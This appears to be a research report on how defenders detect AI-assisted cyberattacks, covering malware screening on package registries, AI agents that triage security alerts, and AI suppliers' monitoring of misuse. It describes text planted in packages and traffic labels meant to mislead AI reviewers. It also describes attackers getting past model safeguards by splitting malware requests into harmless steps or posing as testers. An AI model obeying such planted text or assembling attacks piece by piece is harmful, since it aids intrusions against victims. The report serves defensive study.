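| Packj, reading code | Rules that flag any sensitive function | 50.4% | 98.7% | 66.7% |
| Packj, running code | Isolated machine | 56.8% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| GuardDog | Rules that follow data | 97.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| SAP (best version) | Trained classifier | 94.5% | 83.5% | 88.7% |
| SocketAI | Language model, code alone | 98.2% | 44.4% | 61.2% |
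| IntelGuard | Language model with reports on past malware | 98.2% | 93.8% | 96.0% |
| IntelGuard or MalPacDetector | Flags a package if either tool does | 96.8% | 97.2% | 97.0% |

The best pair, with an F1 of 97.02%, combines IntelGuard with a trained classifier that makes different mistakes from IntelGuard's. Adding a tool can also make the overall results worse. When Guo and colleagues combined GuardDog with Packj's code reader, they caught 665 more malicious releases but raised 6,015 more false alarms.

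SocketAI and IntelGuard ran on the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the large gap in recall comes from how each system uses it. SocketAI asks the model to challenge its own findings, and the model often dropped correct ones. Guo and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI from a published description, so the company's own product may do better. IntelGuard first searches a library for similar malicious code and an expert's explanation of it. Guo, Song and colleagues built the library from security companies' reports (*Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, 2026). They also ran IntelGuard on PyPI from July to September 2025 and found 54 previously unreported malicious packages. PyPI's staff confirmed and removed 24 of them.

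In April 2026, GitHub, which owns npm, said npm receives over 30,000 packages a day. GuardDog, the fastest tool, took 2.55 seconds per package, so one computer could check about 34,000 a day, slightly more than that. SocketAI took 146 seconds per package, so about 50 copies would have to run day and night to keep up.

Trained tools caught a smaller share of newer malware. One version of SAP caught 87% of the malware published in 2021 but only 39% of the malware from 2023. Another classifier, Cerebro, fell from 77% on malware from 2022 to 27% on malware from 2024–25. Guo and colleagues found that malware had become simpler. The average malicious package made 12.5 calls to sensitive functions in 2021 and 6.8 in 2023. Classifiers that had learned to detect elaborate, encoded code missed packages that ran one short command.

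IntelGuard caught more than 91% of the malware from every period since 2021, and GuardDog's detection rate recovered to 91% on the newest malware. Guo and colleagues attribute that recovery to updates to GuardDog's rules. They ran only one version of each tool, though, so the result may only mean that the current rules suit recent malware. Classifiers can be updated too. When Montaruli and colleagues added 80 days of recent PyPI releases to their training data, recall on later releases rose from 71% to 83%, at a false positive rate of 1%.

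The comparison may overstate how well the two best-performing tools, IntelGuard and GuardDog, work. Wenbo Guo is the first author of both the comparison and the IntelGuard paper. IntelGuard's library covers known malware from a public database that also supplied some of the malware in the comparison, so the library may have described some of the test packages. The researchers also used GuardDog to find the lines of code that experts reviewed to decide which packages were malicious.

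The test also contained almost as many malicious packages as harmless ones, unlike any registry. The best pair wrongly flagged about 2.8% of the harmless packages. At that rate, npm's 30,000 daily packages would set off roughly 840 false alarms a day. If 300 of those packages were malicious, only about a quarter of the alerts would be real. The false alarm rate on npm could be lower, because popular packages are larger than most and set off more false alarms.

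### Screening PyPI and one company's packages

In Montaruli and colleagues' 37-day run on PyPI, with malware at its real-world frequency, the strict 0.1% setting flagged 92 malicious packages and raised 81 false alarms, or 2.2 a day. The researchers chose this setting because PyPI's maintainers had told other researchers that they could spend about 20 minutes a week on screening. PyPI started its own scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it produced too many false alarms.

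Montaruli and colleagues calculate that the false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week to review, at one minute per alert. But reviewers have to open every alert to find out which are false, and reviewing them all would take about 33 minutes a week. That exceeds the maintainers' time budget, even though the detector missed more than half of the malware.

A company has an easier job because it only needs to watch the packages it uses. In the same 37 days, the researchers screened 1,596 releases of the 584 Python packages behind some products of a multinational software company. With so few releases to check, they could use the looser setting of 10%, at which the detector had caught 91% of the malware on PyPI. It raised 46 false alarms, or 1.24 a day. That is under 3% of the releases, so established packages evidently look less suspicious than the average upload.

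Nobody attacked any of the company's packages in those 37 days, so the trial measured the burden of screening but not whether it would catch an attack on them. The 91% comes from PyPI as a whole, where most malware arrives as new packages, but an attack on this company would more likely have come through an update. Montaruli and colleagues say they reported 346 malicious packages in total. That matches the 92 from this run plus 254 from an earlier 80-day run on PyPI, which leaves none from the company's list.

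### Flagging a package and explaining it

*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* tested 13 models on flagging malicious packages and, separately, on naming the malicious behaviour, because a reviewer who has to confirm an alert needs to know what the package does wrong.

The models' average F1 scores for flagging malware ranged from 0.40 to 0.99, with GPT-4.1 scoring highest. Most models caught nearly all the malware but also flagged many harmless files. The average F1 was 0.74 when the researchers simply asked for a verdict, but fell to 0.23 when they included a few worked examples in the request. The researchers calculated that a model that flagged everything would have scored 0.14. These scores are rough because the flagging test used one file from each of 103 packages, only ten of them malicious. The harmless packages were also unusually short,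 at 260 lines or fewer.

The models were worse at identifying what a malicious package does, which the researchers tested on all 370 in their collection. Their F1 score was 0.69 when choosing among seven broad categories, such as stealing data or evading detection, and 0.48 when choosing among 47 specific signs. Only 135 of about 51,000 answers listed exactly the right signs, but that is a harsh standard because a package often showed eight or nine at once. More than nine in ten answers included at least one correct sign. The researchers conclude that language models should pick out packages for people to review and should not be relied on to explain them.

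An agent that can investigate does better than a model that answers in one go. In *CHASE*, Toda and Mori (2026) built a system in which one model plans the investigation and assigns tasks to two others, one that decodes disguised code and one that looks up web addresses and downloads whatever the package would have fetched. On 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless Python packages, CHASE caught 98.4% of the malware and raised two false alarms, a rate of 0.08%. Its analysis of the eight malicious packages it missed had run past a 20-minute limit, and it identified all eight when the researchers tried again.

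CHASE took a median of 4.5 minutes per analysis. It uses fairly small open-weight models, and one graphics processor could run ten analyses at once. At that pace, one processor would need about 19 hours to analyze an average day's releases from Montaruli and colleagues' PyPI study. Toda and Mori still suggest using CHASE as a second stage, after a fast scanner has cleared most packages.

CHASE had some advantages in testing that it would lose on a working registry. The malware it was tested on came from a public collection, so other people had already studied it. In Toda and Mori's worked example, seven security vendors had already marked the package's download address as malicious. A registry that screens a package within minutes of its publication will often find no such record. CHASE also reads only the files that run when someone installs or imports a package, and an earlier study found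 that about 12% of malicious packages keep their harmful code elsewhere.

Results for the same tool can differ widely between tests. GuardDog did very well in the npm comparison. On Toda and Mori's Python packages, it caught a similar share of the malware, 85%, but wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless packages. When Montaruli and colleagues held it to a false positive rate of 1% on another Python collection, it caught less than 7% of the malware. GuardDog uses different rules for the two languages, so some variation is natural, but a registry would be unwise to choose a screener based on one published score.

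All the language models in these studies are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which would probably make fewer mistakes in reading code. But that improvement helps less when a package contains only part of the attack.

### What the tests leave out

The most serious omission is malware added to an existing package through an update. PyPI (2026) explains in its report on the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks of March 2026 that most malware on the registry arrives as a new package, often with a name that imitates a popular one. In these two attacks, someone added malware to packages already in widespread use. It happened again in November, when attackers published two malicious versions of a Microsoft package for building AI agents, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. According to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases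 hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, the malware searched for credentials to Microsoft's cloud and to GitHub's build service every time Python started.

None of the four studies gives a separate catch rate for poisoned updates, but it is probably lower than the overall rates they report. In the test of 13 models, half of the malicious packages had 36 lines of code or fewer, and the models had more trouble with longer packages. A popular package may have tens of thousands of lines, nearly all of them harmless. A screener that treats a long history and many users as signs of safety would also be more likely to miss a poisoned update.

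A screener has one advantage with an update, because it can compare the new version with the old one and read only what changed. Ten new lines that collect passwords stand out much more in a list of changes than in a whole program. Guo and colleagues list several tools that make such comparisons, but none was publicly available for their test. It would be useful to know how well current models screen updates this way, because the most damaging attacks arrive as updates.

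Attackers can also spread harmful behaviour over several packages. On 3 December 2026, The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* described an eight-package campaign that the security company Island had found on PyPI, where it had been active since 25 September. One package, mailreader, was a working tool for reading email that also contained hidden malicious data. A second package, confext, published from a different account, contained the code that turned this data into a running program. A screener that examined either package alone would have found nothing clearly wrong.

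The malware also stayed inactive during ordinary tests. It ran only if the program had already loaded a particular part of requests, a widely used Python package, and it used the name of that part as the key to decrypt itself. A scanner that loaded mailreader alone would have classified it as harmless. Island calls this technique DevGating. It defeats many isolated tests, but a screener could test each new package inside a realistic project, with its companion packages and other common ones installed. That would take more work per package, and attackers could then look for some other difference between a test and a developer's computer.

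Once active, the DevGating malware fetched more code from online storage whose contents its operator could change at any time. Aikido found that in May 2026, poisoned versions of durabletask, another Microsoft package, also downloaded their main program only when a developer first used them. In both cases, the registry never holds the code that does the damage. An agent like CHASE can follow the link, but it retrieves only what is there at that moment, and an attacker can leave something harmless there until the screening is over. A registry can't ban all packages that download things, because many legitimate ones do it too.

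Attackers also put text in packages that is addressed to AI reviewers, in the hope of misleading them.

### What the registries do in practice

GitHub wrote in April 2026 that it scanned every version of every npm package for malware. It found malicious code in hundreds of new packages a day, and a person confirmed each detection before the company acted. GitHub explained that even a 1% false positive rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day.

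At that time the scan did not delay publication, so developers could install a malicious package before anyone had confirmed the alert. In July GitHub announced that it would scan packages before anyone could install them. According to its *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), the scan usually takes about five minutes, after which npm publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Developers now have to label legitimate security tools, which can look like malware to a scanner.

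OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but notes that npm has not named the scanner or published its catch rate or false positive rate. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether screening has improved or merely happens earlier. The post also argues that npm must have automated its blocking, because a five-minute decision leaves no time for human review. That doesn't quite follow, because npm can clear most packages in five minutes and hold doubtful ones for longer.

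CHASE's median analysis fits within five minutes, although the same post predicts that five minutes will allow only quick pattern-matching, which would catch careless attackers and miss the rest. At CHASE's pace, about ten machines like the one Toda and Mori used could handle npm's daily volume. The post is more convincing when it lists attacks that a scan at publication cannot detect, such as a clean first version followed weeks later by a malicious one, which npm would have to catch when it arrives. In September, npm's screening before publication let through four releases containing malware that researchers had already documented.

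PyPI relies more openly on outsiders to report malware. Since it gave up its scanning pilot, it has built a system for reporting malware and a quarantine that stops people installing a suspect project while staff investigate. When attackers compromised LiteLLM for the second time, in October 2026, PyPI quarantined the bad release within two hours because an outside researcher had reported it.

GitHub also warns developers who already depend on a malicious package. According to *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026), a project's owners can opt in to alerts for any npm package version the project uses that is on GitHub's list of known malware. The alerts only cover malware that somebody has already identified. GitHub can use its own detection for npm. *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that extending this detection to eight registries would have taken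 years, so for the others GitHub imports a public list run by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Volunteers and security companies supply the reports for that list.

Outside researchers found many of the best-known cases. Poireault (2026), in *TeamPCP Targets Telnyx Package in Latest Software Supply Chain Attack*, credits the security companies Socket and Endor Labs with discovering the Telnyx attack, and Island uncovered DevGating. These cases make npm look more reliant on outsiders than it is, because security companies publish their findings, while npm's own routine catches seldom make the news. The cases are better evidence of which attacks get past the registries.

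Outsiders can't screen an npm package before publication, so their search begins when the first downloads do. Even a report within minutes may come too late for a popular package unless developers wait before installing new versions. LiteLLM's bad October release, for example, had 49,000 downloads.

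## Can AI investigate the alerts inside an organisation fast enough?

AI can investigate an alert in seconds or minutes, which is fast enough to respond to an intrusion that takes only three hours, but it is less certain to reach the right verdict. In a test from October 2026, five common ways of running an AI triage agent each wrongly closed at least 40% of the alerts that came from an attack, though a better-organised agent closed only 3%. These agents also investigate only when a detector raises an alert, so they miss intrusions that no detector notices.

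### The load and the clock

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) say in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that security analysts face tens of thousands of alerts a day. At ten minutes per alert, a security operations centre (SOC) receiving 10,000 alerts a day would need more than 200 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

Estimates of how many alerts are false alarms vary widely. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that put the share close to 99% and industry reports that put it at 40–45%. The 99% figure comes from a qualitative study of analysts' perceptions, not a count of alerts. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. Many alerts are what Tsegai and colleagues call benign triggers, where a rule correctly spots something suspicious but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. Counting these as false alarms gives a much higher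 share than counting only the alerts from rules that misfired. At one large SOC, 0.01% of alerts were linked to real attacks, which suggests that the higher estimate is closer.

Analysts also have less time than they used to. Greig, citing the FBI's alert, reported that some ARTEX intrusions reached privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. CraftedSignal's *Autonomous Agentic AI-Driven Enterprise Intrusion* (2026) summarises an investigation by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, into a breach that people directing AI agents carried out in less than ten hours. A human red team (authorised testers) would typically have needed about two weeks. Ankura (2026) describes a slower case, in which an attacker using AI took roughly 72 hours to get from first access to broad control of a large Amazon cloud environment.

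These figures don't show how fast a typical intrusion is. The FBI was describing only some ARTEX attacks, the other two are single cases, and each was timed between different points. The comparison with two weeks also depends on whether one counts office hours (about 80) or all hours (336). The agents were eight times as fast by the first count and more than thirty times as fast by the second, so much of their advantage may come from working through the night.

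A SOC's main concern is how much time remains after the first alert. The FBI warned that ARTEX makes so many attempts that it will set off sensors, but works too fast for defenders to keep up easily. An analyst who finds the alert the next morning will therefore usually be too late.

An AI agent can remove most of the wait before the first look at an alert. The best system in Tsegai and colleagues' test took an average of 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, so two copies could handle 10,000 alerts a day for about $1,090. CORTEX, an older system, took a median of 152 seconds, so a SOC would need about 18 copies for the same load. Either system could reach a verdict well within three hours, but an escalated alert still has to wait for a person unless the SOC lets software respond by itself.

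### How an agent handles one alert

Tsegai and colleagues follow one alert through their own system, AIDA. A detector reported a login to a company's mail server from an address inside the company's network and rated the severity 3 out of 15. AIDA received only this alert and had to find any other evidence itself.

It had four ways to search the stored records. It could look for related alerts from the same rule or machine, find every record that mentioned a particular user or address, count events over a period, or look for sudden spikes and rare combinations. It could also look up which machine an identifier referred to.

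AIDA splits the decision among three AI agents. In one case, the first agent searched the records and found seven successful logins to one account from one address within three minutes. It concluded that the logins were too close together for a person and proposed treating them as an attack, with 95% confidence. The second agent, which could see the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, pointed out that there had been no failed logins and no login from outside the network. A mail program that kept reconnecting would leave the same records.

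The third agent made the decision. It needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert, and either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a thorough enough search to close one. If something important is missing, it can send the first agent back to look for it, for up to three rounds in all. In this case it correctly closed the alert. The first agent had been wrong despite its 95% confidence, so a SOC that closed or escalated alerts based on such scores would be taking a risk.

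CORTEX relies more on fixed procedures. One agent reads the alert and chooses among seven procedures, such as checks for new accounts or unusual file access. Other agents then look up the user, the machine and recent activity. For example, one procedure escalates two logins by the same user if they came from places more than 500 miles apart and nobody could have travelled between them in time. If any procedure calls for escalation, the alert goes to an analyst.

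### Why triage agents close real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH to measure how often agents get such decisions wrong. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network, including a multi-stage attack, through a working detection system. They then gave each agent 1,247 of the resulting alerts, one at a time. The attack had caused 225 of them.

The researchers first tested five common approaches, all using GPT-4.1, a model then about 18 months old. The simplest approach, which made at most three searches before deciding, did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst approach had the agent write questions to check its own decision, answer them and then revise the decision. It missed 70.2%, although it processed more than six times as much text as the simplest approach.

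Many of the mistakes began with a search that found nothing. One approach closed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one found a record. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing or in the wrong hour. Attacks that leave few traces are also harder to judge, which could explain some of the difference. But AIDA found records for every attack alert, so the records usually existed.

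Asking an agent to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. In the approach with checking questions, it corrected 25 wrong decisions and made 132 right ones wrong. Most changes in the first approach came without new evidence, so the model was mainly reinterpreting what it had already read.

The agents also put too little effort into investigating alerts before closing them. Closing an alert is riskier than escalating it, because an analyst will check an escalated alert but nobody may ever look at a closed one again. Yet all five approaches searched about as much before closing an alert as before escalating one, and four of them found fewer records before closing.

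AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, with the same model and search tools. It averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. The gain in catching attacks seems to come from how its first agent searches and from that agent's instruction to treat an empty search as an unanswered question, rather than from the argument between its agents. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the first agent working alone caught the same share of attack alerts as the full system, 92.6%, with less than a fifth of the text. The other two agents mainly reduced false alarms, from about five down to one. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may have improved its results.

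AIDA's results depended heavily on the model it used, but bigger models were not always better. It did as well with Qwen3.5 9B, an open-weight model small enough for a company to run itself, as it had with GPT-4.1. With Llama 3.1 8B, an older model of similar size, it caught only 9% of the attack alerts.

ALERT-BENCH had an unusual selection of attack alerts, because all but five came from the attacker's early scanning of web servers, which internet-facing companies see constantly. Of those five, AIDA missed all three about scanning for other services and one of the two about the attacker gaining more privileges. Five alerts are too few to give a reliable miss rate, but a SOC would most want to catch the privilege alerts. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second recording that covered a wider range of attack steps.

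Defenders can also miss many alerts and still detect the intrusion. All 225 attack alerts came from one attack, and even the worst approach escalated 67 of them. An analyst who followed up any of these might have found the whole attack. The miss rates in this test therefore understate how well the agents would detect a noisy attacker. But if a quiet intruder set off only one alert, a 40% miss rate would mean a 40% chance of missing the intrusion.

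Analysts using AIDA would still have many false alarms to check. It wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. In a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, one of them a real attack, that rate would send analysts nearly 120 harmless alerts a day. At ten minutes each, these would take about 20 hours to check, compared with almost 1,700 hours for all 10,000.

### Tests on alerts from working SOCs

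Investigating alerts is harder for agents in a real company, where the right decision often depends on local knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on investigations from real SOCs in more than ten kinds of situation. They report a false positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. Their definition of this rate is ambiguous, so the figures are more useful for comparing the two systems than for predicting a SOC's workload.

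The paper also doesn't report CORTEX's recall. It does report an F1 score of 0.78 for alerts that needed action, so recall must be between 64% and 100%, depending on precision. This makes the paper poor evidence about missed attacks, though it is decent evidence that several specialised agents make better decisions than one. Four of its seven authors work for Fluency Security, a company in this business.

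*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) comes closer to measuring missed attacks in a working SOC. The researchers, from the technology company Baidu and East China Normal University, used recorded alerts that analysts at a large enterprise had closed or escalated. For each of four alert types, their system studied 100 older alerts and wrote instructions for itself. It could keep only instructions that caught every threat among those 100. The researchers then tested the instructions on 150 later alerts. The last column of the table is calculated from their accuracy figures.

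| Type of alert | Threats among the 150 later alerts | Threats caught | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs on a machine | 60 | 80.7% | 76% |
| Theft of login credentials | 19 | 100% | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 98% |

The system caught every phishing threat and every credential theft partly because it was cautious and left more than half of the harmless alerts for people. The perfect result in the last row is based on only five threats. For suspicious programs, the system missed about one threat in five, although its instructions had caught every such threat among the older alerts. A competing method's detection rate fell much further on the same alerts, from 99% of the older threats to 58% of the later ones. A SOC should therefore be wary of an agent whose good results come only from past alerts.

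The test treated the analysts' own decisions as correct, so if they had wrongly closed an alert about a real attack, it would count that attack as harmless. Chen and colleagues recommend that people keep checking a sample of the alerts the system closes. This is sensible, but it reveals rare mistakes slowly. If one closed alert in 100,000 hid an attack, a SOC that checked 500 closed alerts a day would find such a mistake about once every 200 days.

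Few studies have tested AI on real alerts. A May 2026 survey by Ndichu and colleagues covered 87 studies of AI for screening alerts, of which nine used real data from a security operations centre or a working deployment. Only two of the 20 studies on language models and other generative AI did so. In one, Microsoft tested its own security assistant on 149 novice analysts, who worked about 26% faster and 7% more accurately with it. The other followed 45 analysts for ten months and found that they used GPT-4 mostly to understand commands and to write or edit text. The survey gives no rate of missed attacks for either study.

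Older kinds of machine learning have better field results. Ndichu and colleagues describe a 2021 system that caught 99.6% of the most critical alerts at one organisation, with almost no false alarms. (Tao Ban, who led that study, is also an author of the survey.) But the system was trained on that organisation's alerts, and only one of the 87 studies showed that its results carried over to a different environment.

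Tests against an attacker who adapts are even rarer. Ndichu and colleagues found that research on triage and on language models had largely neglected them. Their search ended in April 2026, but the two newer studies don't include such tests either. ALERT-BENCH replays a recording, which cannot react to the defender, and Chen and colleagues assume that nobody tampers with the alerts their system learns from.

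Attackers can influence a triage agent because they write some of what it reads. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) warns that attack tools may give their own traffic reassuring labels such as "authorized" or "security-scan". An experienced analyst might find such a label suspicious, but nobody has measured how often it would mislead a language model. Attackers could also hide longer instructions to the model where they put these labels.

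### Do AI-run intrusions stand out?

AI-run intrusions have so far been fairly easy to notice. The NCSC considers the current frameworks noisy, and Martin reports that it also found they search more exhaustively than human attackers without such tools. An exhaustive search sets off more alerts than an attack that goes straight to a known weakness.

The FBI lists several general signs of an AI agent at work: unusually fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered credentials. ARTEX may also send sudden bursts of traffic, query many parts of a system in quick succession and create account names within seconds. A person who gets an error message usually stops to think, while an agent may send a corrected request almost at once.

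Existing detectors should recognise much of this activity. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, supports the NCSC's view that the frameworks give attackers no new techniques. The frameworks also try a wider variety of routes, which gives detectors more chances to catch them. By November, CISA had responded to many incidents involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators.

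*ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) describes attackers as giving up stealth for speed. This is reasonable while many security operations centres (SOCs) take longer to react than the intrusion takes to finish. In one example Ankura gives, the security company Huntress investigated an attacker who had mapped a victim's network with a script that a language model had apparently written. Huntress thought the script had let the attacker prioritise speed and aggression over stealth.

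However, defenders can miss even an intrusion that leaves many traces. Greig reports that ARTEX is good at finding systems that get less security attention, such as supplier portals, old services and the servers behind mobile apps. These systems are also the least likely to send their logs to the SOC.

An intruder may also become harder to detect after getting in. The FBI warns that attackers are taking over service accounts, which are logins that programs use, and the digital tokens that let one program call another. An intruder using these can blend into normal business activity. The FBI's signs of an attack are also less useful here, because legitimate programs send bursts of requests all day and retry failed ones within a fraction of a second. A detector that looks for inhuman speed would flag a person's account that suddenly behaved this way, but could easily overlook an AI agent using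 a service account.

The NCSC warned that agents may not stay this noisy if later frameworks prioritise stealth. Slowing an agent down to avoid detection takes little technical skill and might not set the attacker back much. The agents in Unit 42's case could have worked at a fifth of their speed and still finished in about two days, compared with two weeks for a human team. An operator who runs many intrusions at once can also let each one take longer. Making an agent choose its steps more carefully is harder, because it has to predict which ones will trigger an alert, but a more capable model should do this better.

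A slower attacker gives defenders more time. If an intrusion takes two days instead of three hours, an alert that waits overnight may still be useful. The extra time helps only if the quieter intrusion raises an alert at all. None of these agencies or companies describes a framework that works slowly on purpose, but one that did so successfully would probably not appear in their reports.

An attacker could also deliberately set off 100,000 harmless-looking alerts, hiding the important one and overwhelming any human team. AIDA could read them all for about $11,000, which many companies would pay during an attack, but it would still pass on more than a thousand false alarms.

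### Intrusions that raise no alert

An intruder could steal the token of a program that copies invoices every night and use it to read the same invoices from the same machine. No rule would fire, because this matches the program's normal activity, so even a triage agent with perfect judgement would have no alert to investigate. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that AIDA starts only after a detector has raised an alert, and the same is true of CORTEX and REFINE. AIDA's 3% miss rate applies only to alerts, so a SOC could miss a far higher share of all intrusions.

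Once triage is good, a company gains more from recording and detecting more activity than from triaging alerts slightly more accurately. For example, if detectors raise an alert for 60% of intrusions and the triage agent escalates 97% of those, the SOC learns of about 58% of all intrusions. A perfect triage agent would raise this only to 60%, while detectors that raised an alert for 80% of intrusions would raise it to about 78% with the same agent.

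Faster triage can still improve detection indirectly. If an agent can check an alert for 11 cents, a SOC can afford to restore noisy rules that its overloaded analysts had silenced, some of which would have caught real attacks. Each extra 10,000 harmless alerts would cost about $1,090 to screen, and at AIDA's error rate the agent would mistakenly escalate nearly 120 of them to analysts. A rule that catches one extra intrusion a year might be worth that for a bank but not for a small manufacturer.

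A SOC could also have an AI agent search the logs for intrusions that raised no alert, as human threat hunters do. The agent would have to start without the user, machine and time that an alert provides. Nobody tested AIDA, CORTEX or REFINE on this task, but AIDA's one miss in the second recording suggests it would be difficult. AIDA searched for a web address that appeared only once in the attacker's scan, found nothing except the original alert, and closed that alert without seeing the rest of the scan.

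## Can the companies that supply AI models see attackers using them?

Suppliers can see attackers who use their own services, but they have often recognised an attack only after it had done serious damage. Attackers can avoid monitoring by running an open-weight model themselves, or disguise their activity by using somebody else's account. Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted attacks a supplier could have seen.

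### What a supplier can see

An intruder who uses a stolen access token to copy a company's invoices may not trigger any alert at the company. But if the intruder uses an AI agent that runs on a commercial service, the supplier of that service receives the instructions to find the invoices and much of what the agent reads. The supplier may then have better evidence of the intrusion than the victim does.

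A company that supplies an AI model may see evidence of an attack before the victim does. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The users of 560 accounts (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, which people often do before they have a victim. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move between machines inside a network.

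A supplier that sees someone use its model to write malware can't tell whether they ever use the malware, unless they come back for more help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the same limit for propaganda campaigns, which the company can see people plan but can't follow once they go live. An agent that carries out the intrusion itself leaves the supplier a much fuller record, so attackers who delegate more work to a commercial model reveal more of what they do.

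### How suppliers look for misuse

The quickest check is a classifier that estimates whether an exchange is harmful and can block a request before the user gets an answer. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic uses such filters on its most capable models to stop activities like ransomware development and mass data theft. Google also uses classifiers for its Gemini models, along with protections built into the models.

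A filter that judges each exchange separately can miss an attack spread over hundreds of them. To catch such attacks, a supplier can have a model summarise each exchange and then look for patterns across the summaries. GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign of September 2025, got past Claude's safeguards at first, but Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Repetitive prompts can also reveal attackers. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of them to analyse known flaws and test code that exploited those flaws.

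Suppliers also examine accounts, including their email addresses, payment cards and network connections. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account whose registered email address had reportedly also sent phishing messages. If Anthropic suspects that someone is reselling access or connecting from a country it doesn't serve, it can ask them for proof of identity and ban their account if they don't provide it.

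Human investigators can add evidence from other sources. In another *Cyber Operation* case study (2025), OpenAI connected accounts to Russian-speaking criminals who had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists outside partners and public information among its sources of leads, so some of the activity that suppliers detect first comes to their attention through outside information.

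Finally, a supplier can warn the victims. The warning can be unusually precise, because the record of an agent's work may show which systems it entered and what it took. A warning is most valuable before the attack. In one case, Google found criminals preparing to exploit an unknown flaw in a popular administration tool on a large scale. It alerted the tool's developers and may have prevented the attack. Google believes the criminals found the flaw with an AI model other than Gemini, so monitoring its own model would not have revealed the plan.

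### Telling attackers from security testers

Attackers can make each request look harmless by asking for one piece at a time. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-speaking users who, after ChatGPT blocked their direct requests, asked for help with separate coding steps that they could assemble into malware. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* reports that the people behind an earlier malware campaign, ScopeCreep, used temporary email accounts for single sessions and made a small improvement in each. As a result, little in any one session looked suspicious, and no account built up a history.

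Legitimate penetration testers send many of the same requests as attackers. Their permission to attack a system is usually in a contract that the supplier never sees, so attackers can claim to have it. One group told Gemini to act as a security expert auditing routers. Others posed as students in hacking competitions, as iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports.

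Attackers with genuine credentials might well pass a check of their identity and profession. One criminal in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws, from two companies that the same criminal had broken into and extorted. Anthropic also identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as computer science undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was applying for a hacking job at another.

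Suppose there are 50 legitimate testers for every attacker, and each tester sends a certain kind of request as often as each attacker does. A filter that blocks the request will stop 50 testers for every attacker. To do better, the supplier needs a signal that is much more common among attackers than among testers.

The number of hacking techniques someone uses is a poor signal of the risk they pose. Guru and colleagues found that GTG-1002 had used Claude for 30 techniques, while several accounts they rated low-risk had used it for more. GTG-1002 differed in having a framework that let Claude chain the techniques together. Anthropic is developing ways to detect such behaviour, which seems more promising than judging single requests. But professional testers use such frameworks too, as ARTEX's origins show.

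### What the suppliers have reported

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, including some used for scams, propaganda and state surveillance as well as hacking. Anthropic's 832 accounts all involved hacking, but they are only the banned accounts it knew enough about to analyze in detail. Google's May 2026 report describes many groups but gives no total. Since one network can use thousands of accounts, these figures can't be added together or used to rank the companies.

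Anthropic's September 2026 report is the most informative about harm. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they are probably worse than average.

| Attackers | Targets | Some of the harm Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations | Mail records from at least eight organisations; more than 300,000 national identity records |
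| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Several companies, including an airline | More than a terabyte from one technology provider; data belonging to about 200 customers of another company |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 organisations | Student data from one company; citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations, with access to at least 14 | An estimated 12–26 gigabytes, including records of political donors and members |

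Much of this damage presumably came before the bans, since Anthropic learned about it largely from the attackers' use of Claude. The company gives few dates showing how quickly it noticed each group. The hacktivist worked for a month using stolen API keys, which let a program use a paid AI service at the key owner's expense. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen key for about three weeks.

An intrusion can succeed within hours. In one ShinyHunters case, the attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A supplier that takes even a day to recognise such an attack will be too late to help that victim, though a ban or a warning may still protect the next target.

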